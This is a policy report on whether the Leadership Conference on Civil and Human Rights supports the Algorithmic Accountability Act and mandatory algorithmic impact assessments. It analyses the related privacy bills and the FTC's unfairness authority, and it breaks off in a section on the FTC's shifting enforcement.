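# The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Algorithmic Accountability Act and mandatory impact assessments

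## What would the Algorithmic Accountability Act require?

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a coalition of more than 240 U.S. civil rights organizations. Civil rights and labor leaders founded it in 1950, and it lobbies Congress and federal agencies. In September 2023 it launched a Center for Civil Rights and Technology, which works on artificial intelligence, privacy and related policy. The coalition wants Congress to require companies to study the automated systems they use in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and health care.

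The Algorithmic Accountability Act would create such a duty. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* as S. 2164 in June 2025. Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced a companion bill, H.R. 5511, that September. Both bills leave much of the detail to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency. The FTC would have two years from enactment to write regulations, which would take effect two years after it issued them, so companies could go about four years without any new duty. After that, it would be unlawful to break the regulations or to knowingly give substantial help to a company that breaks them. A private contract could not waive the rules.

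### Which decisions and which companies count

The Senate bill defines an automated decision system broadly, as any software or process that computes a result that "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". The definition covers machine learning and simple scoring formulas, but excludes web hosting, data storage and other background infrastructure.

A critical decision is one with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on a person's life. The effect must concern access to, or the cost, terms or availability of, education, employment, essential utilities (including internet access and transportation), family planning, financial services, health care, housing or legal services. The FTC could add comparable services by regulation. S. 2164 calls any procedure that uses an automated decision system to make a critical decision an "augmented critical decision process". The definition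 probably still covers a process in which a recruiter looks at a computer's score and then makes the final choice, because the score only has to be a basis for the decision.

The Senate text then sets out who has to do the assessing. A covered entity must fall under the FTC's jurisdiction, which excludes banks and federal credit unions even though lending is on the list of critical decisions. Within that jurisdiction, a company that uses automated systems to make critical decisions is a covered entity if it meets any one of these tests:

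- It had more than $50 million in average annual gross receipts, or more than $250 million in equity value, over a three-year period.
- It uses identifying information on more than one million consumers, households or devices to develop or deploy automated decision systems.
- A company that meets either of those tests substantially owns, operates or controls it.

Lower thresholds apply to vendors. A firm with more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value is a covered entity if it supplies a system that it built for one of the larger companies to use in making critical decisions, or that it reasonably expects one of them to use that way. A company that met the criteria at any time in the previous three years is still covered. The dollar amounts rise with inflation.

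These figures match the commonly cited ones, though short summaries of the bill can mislead. Legisletter's *H.R. 5511*, a bill-tracking site's guide to the House version, describes the first tier as any company above the thresholds. Under the Senate text, size alone is not enough, so a manufacturer with $500 million in receipts that makes no critical decisions with software would have no obligations.

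According to Legisletter, the House bill has the same thresholds, timetable and enforcement scheme as the Senate bill. But according to Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, a summary of the House text, H.R. 5511 replaces the Senate's two terms with "covered algorithm". This means a computational process that uses machine learning, natural language processing, artificial intelligence or similar techniques, and that affects actions such as ranking information, making decisions or helping people make them. The difference is new, since Clarke's 2023 bill still used the Senate's wording, and it could matter for simple systems. A spreadsheet that gives an applicant ten points for a degree and five for each year of experience is plainly an automated decision system under S. 2164, but a lawyer could argue that it falls outside the House definition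 because it uses nothing similar to machine learning.

### What an assessment contains

The bill defines an impact assessment as the "ongoing study and evaluation" of a system or process and its impact on consumers. A "consumer" is any individual, including a job applicant. Companies would have to assess a critical decision process before they deploy it and again while it is in use. The Senate bill lists thirteen tasks, each qualified by "to the extent possible".

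For a new process, the company first describes how the old one worked, what harm or failures it knows of, and why it wants to replace it. This seems sensible, since flawed screening software might still improve on the recruiters it replaces.

Of the bill's requirements, performance testing is the most directly relevant to civil rights. A company would have to record how it defines success, how the system performs in tests and in real use, and how the two compare. If it skipped any of this, it would have to explain why. It must also evaluate "differential performance" by race, color, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status and veteran status, and by combinations of these.

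That requirement has two weaknesses. It covers only characteristics the company has information about, although the bill anticipates that companies may infer these from proxies such as ZIP codes. The bill also doesn't define differential performance. One employer might compare the share of each group that passes a screen, while another might compare how often the screen rejects people in each group who would have done the job well. The same software can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The FTC could choose a measure in its regulations, but the bill doesn't require it to.

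Other tasks cover privacy and security, the source and quality of the data behind the system, staff training, and whether some uses of the system ought to be off limits. The company also assesses whether it offers the people it judges notice that a system is in use, a way to opt out, a way to contest the result, and an explanation of which factors would have changed it. Yvette Clarke's office (2025) describes one aim of the bill as "empowering consumers to make informed choices", but the bill gives nobody a right to opt out or appeal. A company that offers neither would have to document that.

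The company must also consult, as far as possible, its own staff and independent outsiders, including advocates for affected groups. It must record which recommendations it rejected and why. The bill includes independent auditing only as one way to do this consultation, so a company could comply without letting an outside auditor examine the system. If a task proves infeasible, the company must document what it tried and what prevented it from succeeding. The bill's examples of obstacles include missing information about another firm's software and demographic data that is too sensitive to collect.

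### What reaches the FTC and the public

The company must keep the full assessment until three years after the system goes out of use. The FTC gets only a summary report, first before the company deploys a new system and then every year. Under the Senate text, the summary includes the system's purpose and data, the test results, the evaluation of differential performance, any likely harm the company identified and its response, and a list of the tasks it found infeasible. The company need not include its reasons for leaving a harm in place or the outside advice it turned down, unless the FTC adds those items. Legisletter counts the consultation record as a gain for advocacy groups, but the bill does not require a company to show it to them.

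The public would see less again. The FTC would run a searchable, downloadable repository, update it quarterly, and open it within 180 days of the regulations taking effect. Each entry has to show:

- the company's name and the specific critical decision;
- any uses of the system that the company publicly prohibits;
- the data sources and the type of metrics used to judge performance, to the extent possible;
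- a link to instructions for contesting a decision or opting out, if the company has any.

That list does not include test results. The FTC might be able to publish more, since the list sets a minimum, but the bill also requires the agency to consider how to minimize commercial risk to companies. A separate annual report would contain broad trends, aggregated statistics and anonymized lessons.

To handle the work, the FTC would set up a new technology bureau under a Chief Technologist, and it would have two years from enactment to bring in 50 or more people to staff it. The FTC's chair could hire 25 more people for the Division of Enforcement in the Bureau of Consumer Protection. Wyden's office announced the same total of 75 new staff for the previous version of the bill in *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The bill authorizes "such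 sums as are necessary" for the new staff, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

### What a company must do when it finds harm

The Senate bill's central requirement is that a company "attempt to eliminate or mitigate, in a timely manner" any likely material negative impact of a critical decision process that has legal or similarly significant effects on a consumer's life. An honest attempt that fails would seem to satisfy this requirement. The bill mentions withdrawing a system from the market as one possible step, but does not require it.

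If the company leaves a harm in place, it must document its rationale, including the "non-discriminatory, compelling interest" that justifies inaction and why it cannot serve that interest by other means. The language is demanding, since American courts use "compelling interest" when they apply their strictest review to government discrimination. But here the company itself decides whether its reason qualifies, and it keeps the written justification in its own files. The FTC could probably still demand those files in an investigation, because the bill preserves its existing powers.

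The FTC would treat a violation of the Act as a violation of a rule against unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general and other officials authorized by a state could also sue in federal court on behalf of the state's residents. They would notify the FTC first where feasible, and the FTC could join the case. The Act would give individuals no private right of action, so a person harmed by a system could not sue under it. The Act would not preempt state, tribal or local laws, so a state could keep or pass stricter rules, including rules that let individuals sue.

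### A worked example

For example, an employer with $80 million in average annual receipts that buys a résumé screener would be a covered entity, because it exceeds the $50 million threshold and hiring is a critical decision. It would have to tell the vendor that it is a covered entity. The vendor would also be covered if it had more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value.

Before launch, the employer describes how its recruiters previously sorted résumés, tests the screener (perhaps on past applications), and files an initial summary report. In its first year of use, the screener passes 60 of 200 applicants from one group, or 30%, and 30 of 150 from another, or 20%. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.67. If the screener's underlying pass rate were the same for both groups, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

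The 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio of pass rates below 0.8 as a warning sign of disparate impact, meaning unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. The second group would have needed 36 passes instead of 30 to reach that ratio. The Algorithmic Accountability Act sets no such threshold. The employer would have to evaluate differential performance, most obviously by comparing pass rates, but it might choose another measure if the FTC's regulations allowed it. If it neither held nor inferred data on group membership, it might never calculate the 0.67 ratio, and would list the missing data as an obstacle.

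Assuming that it does measure pass rates, the information would travel as follows.

| Information | Employer's own file | Summary report to the FTC | Public repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's name, and that it screens job applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type of metric (pass rates) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if possible |
| Results by group (30% and 20%) | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Steps taken to narrow the gap | Yes | Yes | Not required |
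| Reasons for leaving the gap in place | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| How to contest a rejection, if there is a way | Yes | Yes | Link |

If the gap counts as a likely material negative impact, the employer would next have to try to fix it. That it counts seems hard to deny, since it affects who gets considered for work. The employer might drop a criterion that penalizes career breaks, ask the vendor to retrain the model, or have recruiters reread the rejected résumés. If the ratio rose only to 0.7, the employer could document its reasons for stopping there and keep using the screener. The Act would not require it to reach 0.8, switch the software off, reconsider the 120 people the screener rejected from the second group, or tell them about the gap.

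If the employer filed no report, or found the gap and did nothing, the FTC or a state attorney general could bring a case. A rejected applicant could not sue under the Act, but could still sue under existing employment discrimination law. The applicant's lawyers might well ask the court for the assessment, and the bill does not protect it from disclosure.

### History and status

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) dates the first version of the Act to 2019. Wyden and Clarke reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but no version has become law. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* has the same thresholds and core definitions as the current Senate bill, so the main design has been stable since 2023. The number of Senate sponsors fell from twelve in 2023 to eight in 2025.

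All current sponsors are Democrats, eight in the Senate and 31 in the House. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), a tracking page for the Senate bill, showed no action as of early September 2026 beyond the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Wyden introduced it. At the end of August, LegiScan showed no action on the House bill after its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee. As of December 2026, both bills have almost no time left, because they will lapse if they have not become law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce the Act under new numbers and start over in committee.

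## Has the Leadership Conference endorsed the Act or similar bills?

The Leadership Conference does not appear to have endorsed the Algorithmic Accountability Act or published a statement about it, but it has supported mandatory impact assessments elsewhere. In 2022 it came close to endorsing a privacy bill that required them. In 2024, after lawmakers deleted that requirement from a similar bill, it said the bill should not advance.

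### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Sponsors usually list a bill's supporters when they introduce it, and the Leadership Conference is not on any published list for this Act. Senator Wyden's office named 19 supporters in *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) and 16 in *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). Yvette Clarke's office named six when she introduced the House bill in September 2025. Wyden's office does not appear to have published a list for the 2025 Senate bill.

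The evidence of an endorsement is weaker for the original 2019 bill. In *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), Wyden's office named only three endorsers, but it introduced them with "including", so there may have been others.

Four of the groups on these lists belong to the coalition, according to its online member directory, *The Coalition*, as of August 2026.

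| Version of the Act | Supporters named | Coalition members among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 (partial list) | National Hispanic Media Coalition |
| 2022 | 19 | Access Now, National Hispanic Media Coalition |
| 2023 | 16 | Access Now, Anti-Defamation League, National Hispanic Media Coalition |
| 2025 (House) | 6 | Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law |

The directory doesn't list when members joined, so some of these groups may not have been members when they endorsed the Act. Color of Change, a racial justice group that backed the Act in 2022, 2023 and 2025, is not in the directory, although it often signs letters with the coalition.

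A member's endorsement does not commit the coalition. In 2010, the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops left because it disagreed with the coalition's positions on who should serve as judges. Wade Henderson, then the coalition's president, responded in *Statement by Wade Henderson on the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops' Membership* (2010) that members did not have to accept every policy position and that each kept its "complete sovereignty" over its own decisions. Henderson was defending members' freedom to differ from the coalition, but it seems to follow that members can't commit the coalition either, since it would be odd if four of them could speak for more than 200 others that had kept the same freedom.

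Members have also backed similar bills without the coalition. Senate Democrats proposed the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act in 2019. The Senate Commerce Committee's release, *Senate Democrats Unveil Strong Online Privacy Rights* (2019), included supportive statements from the National Urban League, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee, but no statement from the Leadership Conference. The Lawyers' Committee liked that the bill would require companies to assess their algorithms for bias.

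The coalition endorses some bills by name, which makes its silence on the Algorithmic Accountability Act more noticeable. *Snapshot* (2024), its briefing on AI and privacy policy, lists three Senate bills on AI in elections that it had endorsed: the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, the AI Transparency in Elections Act and the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act. TheGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans* (2025) reports that the coalition's president, Maya Wiley, joined the sponsors of that bill when they presented it in December 2025. For comparison, EPIC posted a formal endorsement of the Algorithmic Accountability Act three days after Clarke's announcement and noted that it had supported the Act since 2019.

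The coalition and 29 other groups did not mention the Act in their July *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), where they asked for mandatory bias testing and audits, including audits by independent third parties. They sent a copy to Clarke, as chair of the Congressional Black Caucus, while her bill was pending. Three of the Act's four endorsers within the coalition signed the letter.

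The second chance came in August, when the Senate Commerce Committee met to amend and vote on several technology bills, a process called markup. In *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026), the coalition's technology center and seven other groups called the markup a "missed opportunity" to protect people from AI. They asked for enforceable federal legislation that requires companies to be transparent and protects against discrimination. They did not mention the Senate version of the Act, which had been before the same committee for more than a year.

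Neither omission proves much, because the coalition did not name any other bill it wanted Congress to pass. Nothing suggests that the coalition objects to the Act. It may prefer to spend its effort on bills that go further, as its favorite privacy bill did.

### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) was a bipartisan House bill on how companies collect and use personal data, and it also contained rules on algorithms. The coalition responded to a draft in *Views on Discussion Draft of The American Data and Privacy Act* (2022), a June 14 letter to the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. This letter is the most detailed evidence of what the coalition likes in an impact assessment requirement.

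It praised three requirements in particular:

- Large companies would assess their algorithms every year and send the assessments to the FTC. The coalition gave Google and Facebook as examples.
- Companies would evaluate algorithms at the design stage, including the data used to train them. The coalition's reasoning was that this would help to catch discriminatory effects before anyone used the system.
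- Companies would have to use independent audits as part of these evaluations.

The annual assessments had to address harms in advertising for housing, education, jobs, health care, insurance and credit. They also had to cover access to public accommodations (businesses and other places open to the public) and disparate impact by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. The FTC could write rules on how companies should submit the assessments.

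The draft was stronger than the Algorithmic Accountability Act because it also required independent audits, included a private right of action and banned the use of personal data to discriminate. The coalition praised all of these provisions together, so its support for the draft is not good evidence that it would support a bill that required little more than impact assessments.

The June letter was not quite an endorsement either. The coalition said it was "encouraged" and called the civil rights protections "strong", but it warned against loopholes that would let companies avoid complying and offered to help improve the text before it was formally introduced.

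The coalition went further in July, when the full committee was about to mark up the bill, by then numbered H.R. 8152. In its *Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2022), it called the ADPPA "the best opportunity to finally provide a strong law" on privacy and civil rights, and argued that the bill went beyond existing state privacy laws, including California's. The coalition still did not use the word "endorse", and it wanted the civil rights protections to remain intact as the bill moved through the House. Its support seems to have been strong but conditional.

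The independent audit requirement had apparently weakened or disappeared between the two letters. In June the coalition wrote that the bill required such audits. In July it repeated its summary of the algorithm rules almost word for word but left out the sentence about audits. Elsewhere in the July letter, it wrote that it continued to believe companies should use an independent auditor for their impact assessments, which it would have had little reason to say if the bill still clearly required one.

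The coalition's summary of the characteristics that the assessments had to cover also no longer included sexual orientation, and the coalition did not comment on the omission. After both changes, it described the bill as the best opportunity. So the coalition seems to have wanted mandatory independent audits, but not enough to give up the bill over them, at least while the bill kept the assessments, the ban on discrimination and the right to sue.

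The committee approved the ADPPA, but the House never voted on it, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress in January 2023.

### The 2023 comments to the NTIA

A few months later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable. The Leadership Conference (2023) replied on June 12, joined by seven other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the National Fair Housing Alliance.

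The coalition's *Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability* contain its plainest general statement in favor of a mandate. The coalition hoped for broad support for federal rules that would ban discrimination and hold companies accountable through concrete measures, such as requiring them to assess the risks of an AI system before using it in "consequential areas". It argued that if the law does not require anyone to assess, test or audit a system, nothing stops the harm until people have already suffered it.

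This supports an idea but leaves open most of what a bill has to settle, such as which companies must do the assessments and who gets to read them. The coalition did explain that, in its view, good accountability would involve companies testing systems in the field as well as before launch. Companies would also consult the communities affected, and an independent evaluator would confirm that the systems were safe and effective. The coalition accepted that different uses might need different kinds of tests and assessments.

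The coalition also wanted assessments to have consequences. In its view, a company should not use a system in consequential decisions until it can show that the system is safe, fair and free of discrimination, and should not use the system at all if it cannot explain how the system informs a decision. The Algorithmic Accountability Act is much more lenient, since a company that finds a harm and fails to fix it may write down its reasons and keep using the system.

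In its comments, the coalition pointed to some existing methods that regulators could borrow. One is the National Fair Housing Alliance's framework for auditing algorithms in housing and lending, which follows a model from planning through monitoring after launch. Another is the civil rights audit, which examines how well a whole company handles civil rights concerns rather than testing a single piece of software. The coalition was less enthusiastic about the voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. It called the framework an important first step but thought it should be judged by whether it measurably reduced risks to civil rights.

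The coalition also answered the common objection that such rules would slow innovation. It compared them to seatbelts and airbags, which carmakers resisted at first, though they now compete on their safety records. The comparison is only partly convincing, because car buyers can see crash ratings, while a rejected job applicant usually can't compare screening software. It works better as an argument for publishing test results than for assessments that companies keep private.

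The comments do not mention the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which was not before Congress at the time. The 2022 bill had lapsed in January, and its sponsors did not reintroduce it until September. The ADPPA had also lapsed, but the coalition still cited it as an example of a bill that would prohibit discrimination by AI, which suggests that the coalition saw the ADPPA as the model for federal legislation.

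### The American Privacy Rights Act

The coalition took its toughest stand on the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024, the successor to the ADPPA. In May, a House subcommittee approved a version with a section on civil rights and algorithms (Section 113), which The Leadership Conference described in its briefing.

One part of Section 113 banned companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. It still allowed them to use data to test their own systems for unlawful discrimination and to widen their pool of applicants or customers. The testing exception matters because a company usually needs data on race or sex to find out whether its software treats groups differently.

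The other part required companies to assess algorithms that help them make "consequential decisions". The duties depended on the company's size and role:

- Large data holders had to carry out full impact assessments. These were companies with $250 million in annual revenue that also processed data on five million people, or sensitive data on 200,000.
- Smaller companies and service providers had to evaluate an algorithm's design if they knowingly developed it.
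- Every company under these rules had either to hire a certified independent auditor or to share its evaluation with the NTIA.

Because the last rule gave companies a choice, even this version did not guarantee an independent audit, though it did ensure that someone outside the company would see the work.

There is no sign that the Leadership Conference formally endorsed the bill, even with Section 113 in it. In May 2024 the coalition brought together civil rights, labor, consumer and technology groups to discuss federal policy. Many of the groups welcomed the auditing rules but worried that lawmakers would remove them under corporate pressure. Some also disliked other parts of the bill, such as its preemption of stronger state laws.

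The worry about corporate pressure was at least half right, since the next draft dropped both parts of Section 113, whatever the reason. On June 21 the coalition's media and telecommunications task force called the removal "completely unacceptable" in *Civil Rights Advocates Decry Removal of Civil Rights Protections in APRA* (2024). (The coalition's later briefing puts the deletion after the bill's formal introduction on June 25, which cannot be right if the task force was already protesting four days earlier.)

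The coalition, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the ACLU led the main response, a June 25 letter to the committee's leaders. The Lawyers' Committee counted 53 other signatories, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Audit Removal From Bill Draft Sparks Civil Rights Worries* (2024) also gave a total of 56 groups. In the *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), the groups asked the committee to postpone its markup and restore the deleted provisions. Otherwise, they wrote, "the bill should not advance". They also complained that lawmakers had made the cuts without consulting them or studying how this would affect the bill's ability to deal with discrimination in areas such as housing, jobs and credit.

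This opposition was conditional, and some members took a harder line on their own. In *Lawyers' Committee Opposes New Draft of American Privacy Rights Act*, the Lawyers' Committee urged members of Congress to vote against the draft unless the civil rights provisions were restored and privacy loopholes were also closed. The National Consumer Law Center (2024), another coalition member, called the draft "worse than no bill". It objected to the loss of the AI impact assessments, the preemption of state consumer laws, and exemptions for credit bureaus and debt collectors.

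It is hard to tell from this episode how much the coalition values assessments in themselves, because lawmakers deleted the ban on discrimination and the assessment rules at the same time, and the coalition demanded both back. Congress never offered a bill that kept the ban but dropped the assessments. The coalition might have accepted one, much as it had apparently tolerated weaker audit rules in 2022.

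Committee leaders canceled the markup on June 27. The coalition welcomed the decision the same day in *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (2024), a title that mostly credits the advocates. In a briefing that September, the coalition more cautiously attributed the cancellation to reported opposition from both advocacy groups and corporations, so the civil rights campaign was probably one cause among several. The committee never voted on APRA, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

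## Why does the coalition want the FTC to enforce assessments?

The Leadership Conference has argued that no law makes companies test automated systems before they harm people, that civil rights laws have not kept up with the technology, and that the FTC can already act against unfair practices in most industries. It made this case in 2022 and 2023, when Lina Khan chaired the FTC and most of the commissioners were sympathetic. The agency's current leaders are not sympathetic, and in August 2026 they announced that the FTC would stop using its power over unfair practices to fight discrimination.

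### The case for testing first

In August 2022 the FTC asked the public whether it should write rules on "commercial surveillance", roughly the ways companies collect, analyze and profit from personal data. The Leadership Conference commented that the FTC should, arguing mainly that nothing prevents harm in advance without mandatory testing. It repeated this argument to the NTIA in 2023.

One of its examples was a program that predicted patients' health needs. The program used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Because Black patients had less access to care, their costs understated how sick they were, and they received less help as a result. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described the bias in *Science* in 2019, when the program was already in wide use.

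This example supports the coalition's argument but also shows that a careless test would not have been enough. A program can predict costs accurately for every group and still be biased, so someone has to ask whether cost is the right thing to predict.

Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which scored candidates from one to five stars, is a more ambiguous example. It learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and marked down applicants who had gone to women's colleges. Amazon scrapped the tool and said it had never been used to evaluate applicants. So a company can catch this kind of flaw voluntarily, though no law required Amazon to look for it.

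Gaps in civil rights law, the coalition's second point, partly explain its interest in the FTC. Most federal discrimination laws cover particular fields, such as employment, housing or credit. The FTC's authority covers "most sectors of the U.S. economy", according to the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) from the Justice Department and other agencies. The FTC had also shown it could impose serious penalties. It had banned one company from using facial recognition for surveillance and made others destroy algorithms they had trained on improperly collected data.

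This authority does not cover nonprofits or banks. The FTC could probably act against a company that sold the health program, but not against a nonprofit hospital that used it.

### What the coalition asked the FTC to require

In its 2022 comments, the coalition in effect asked the FTC to adopt by regulation what Congress had not yet passed. It wanted the three requirements it had praised in the draft ADPPA a few months earlier: annual assessments submitted to the FTC, evaluation of algorithms and their training data at the design stage, and independent audits. It also wanted companies to test a system before using it and again in real use. The second test matters because a résumé screener that does well on old applications may do worse when different people apply or when recruiters trust its scores too much.

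The coalition added that AI systems should not contribute to disparities in outcomes between demographic groups. Taken literally, this is stricter than the usual disparate impact standard, which allows a disparity if the company has a good enough justification. The coalition did not explain what the FTC should do with the assessments.

In June 2023 the coalition made a narrower request in a letter to the FTC, which it wrote with the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and Upturn, a research and advocacy group that works on technology and civil rights. Another 38 groups signed Upturn's *Letter to the FTC on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rulemaking*.

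Upturn (2023) and the other groups said the FTC should first issue a rule "prohibiting discrimination as an unfair practice". They argued that privacy rules could not replace it, because even strong limits on data collection often exempt public records. Companies use these records, including criminal and eviction records, to train software that discriminates.

The second rule would require "reasonable and appropriate measures" to detect and address algorithmic discrimination in sensitive areas. The groups' examples were testing regularly across demographic groups, checking training data, and comparing several models to see whether a less discriminatory one would work about as well.

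The groups modeled the second rule on the FTC's data security work. The FTC has long treated poor data security as an unfair practice, and the groups credited this work with getting companies to take reasonable precautions. A company would similarly break the second rule by failing to take reasonable steps against discrimination.

This approach is more flexible than the one in the coalition's 2022 comments, but it would give the FTC less information. The groups did not ask for annual filings or independent audits, so the FTC might not learn that a company had tested nothing until it opened an investigation. They asked the FTC to handle discrimination separately from privacy and data security, because simpler rules would be clearer for companies and easier for the agency's staff to manage.

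### The unfairness test and Passport Auto

The groups cited the FTC's case against Passport Automotive Group, which owns car dealerships around Washington, D.C., as a model for the first rule. In October 2022 the FTC accused Passport of charging deceptive fees and of charging Black and Latino customers more than white ones. Passport and two of its executives agreed to pay $3.38 million to settle.

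In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, Phillips (2022) explained that Passport added a standard markup of two percentage points to the loans it arranged. Employees could reduce the markup for certain reasons, such as a competing offer, and were supposed to document why. According to the FTC's complaint, Passport did not follow its own checks. Over three years, Black customers paid an average of $291 more in interest than similar white customers, and Latino customers paid $235 more. The disparity came from salespeople's discretion, not software, so the groups were extending the case's reasoning to algorithms.

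Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it meets all three parts of a test.

The test requires a substantial injury. Passport's customers lost money, and although a few hundred dollars is a modest loss for one buyer, the FTC has long counted small losses to many people as substantial. Losing a job or an apartment is usually worse, though harder to value in dollars. The test also refers to injury to "consumers," and a company could argue that job applicants harmed by hiring software are not consumers. The Algorithmic Accountability Act avoids this dispute by defining "consumer" more broadly.

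The harm is not reasonably avoidable. A customer might have bargained harder or gone to another dealer, but only after learning that other people were getting better terms. A rejected job applicant is in an even weaker position because they usually don't see their own score or anyone else's.

The requirement that the harm not be outweighed by benefits is the hardest part of the test to apply to discrimination. Phillips objected that the FTC had treated the disparity itself as the unfair practice. A disparity has no obvious benefits, so on that view a company would almost always lose. If the practice is instead the markup policy, the FTC has a benefit to weigh, because the policy let some customers negotiate cheaper loans.

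Phillips's colleagues defended their approach in a later case against another car dealer, Coulter Motor Company, whose Latino customers allegedly paid nearly $1,200 more in interest and add-on charges. In *Joint Statement*, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024) challenged their critics to say which part of the test the case failed. The challenge was reasonable, but it doesn't answer Phillips's point about what the practice is.

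The same problem would arise with a résumé screener. Nobody benefits from one group's lower pass rate in itself, but the screener might save money and find good workers. Comparing models, as the groups proposed, offers a way to resolve this. If another model finds equally good workers with a smaller gap between groups, no benefit justifies the first model's extra harm. An impact assessment could supply that evidence, which I think is the best reason to link assessments to the unfairness test.

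### Does unfairness cover discrimination at all?

Phillips's more basic objection was that the FTC Act is not a discrimination law. When Congress wants to ban discrimination, it uses the word "discriminate" and specifies which groups and fields it is protecting, but the FTC Act does neither. Phillips suggested that the FTC could use its theory against a music service that recommended more male artists than female ones. In his view, Congress deliberately left the supposed gaps in civil rights law.

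*Dissenting and Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) likewise argues that the FTC should not turn its unfairness power into a general civil rights power unless Congress authorizes it.

Khan and her colleagues replied that the same conduct often breaks two laws. They argued that if discrimination could not also count as unfair, companies that violated a discrimination law would be immune from the FTC Act for the same conduct. This explains why the laws can overlap, but not how the FTC would choose the protected groups in fields where no discrimination law applies. The specific rule the coalition wanted could reduce uncertainty for businesses by listing the groups and fields, but it would not settle whether the FTC had the authority to write that list.

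Business groups raised the same objection against another agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has a similar power over unfair practices, told its examiners in 2022 to treat discrimination as unfair. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Update on Discrimination and Unfairness* describes the lawsuit that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other groups filed in response. In 2023 a federal court in Texas sided with them, holding that such a sweeping power would require a clear grant from Congress.

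That ruling does not bind the FTC in other courts, but the FTC has never won in court on its own theory. The companies in Passport and Coulter settled. Ferguson (2024), then a Republican commissioner and now the FTC's chair, pointed out that the agency left the theory out of a nearly identical case against Asbury Automotive, which intended to contest the case.

The objection seems strong against the first rule in the letter and somewhat weaker against the second. Phillips accepted that poor data security can be unfair, although Congress was hardly thinking about data security when it gave the FTC this power in 1938. A duty to test software that makes important decisions looks similar. But a company could still argue that the FTC needs authority over discrimination to require tests meant to prevent it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would largely avoid the problem by writing the duty to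 assess into law.

### Could the FTC do the work, or should a new agency?

The FTC's record suggests that it would struggle to write broad rules quickly. It first asked for comments on its hidden-fees rule in November 2022 and took 26 months to issue the final version, which covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging (FTC, *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda*, 2025). A more ambitious rule, against agreements that stop workers from joining competitors, drew more than 26,000 comments. A court blocked it before it took effect, and the FTC later withdrew it. A rule on discrimination across the economy would probably have faced a similar challenge.

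The coalition responded to doubts about capacity by calling for more money and, if necessary, more authority. In its 2023 comments to the NTIA, The Leadership Conference considered a proposal from companies including OpenAI and Microsoft for a new federal agency to license AI. It said the idea might have merit, but there were few details and no assurance that the agency would have enough power or resources. Because people were already being harmed, it wanted Congress to fully fund existing agencies while the debate continued.

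This was a sensible position on timing, but it involved a trade-off. A licensing agency could directly enforce the coalition's demand for proof of safety before use, whereas the FTC mostly investigates companies after something has gone wrong. The Algorithmic Accountability Act falls in between, because it would require a report before launch but not the FTC's approval.

### What happened to the rulemaking

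The FTC never proposed a commercial surveillance rule. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, both of whom had received the coalition's 2023 letter. That month, Privacy Daily's *FTC Moving Forward With Trump-Compliant COPPA Rule* (2025) reported that the agency had shelved the broad privacy rule.

The FTC still listed the rule as "potential" in September 2025, but it is missing from the agency's *Regulatory Agenda* of August 2026. That list covers only rules likely to affect small businesses and other small entities, so the omission is not a formal withdrawal. Still, a revival seems unlikely under the current leadership. In January 2026 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, Chris Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking plans, according to Bloomberg Law's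 *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

### Relying on an agency that changes hands

The FTC's enforcement has also moved away from the coalition's position. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes instructions to the agency to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that it had accused of helping users write fake reviews.

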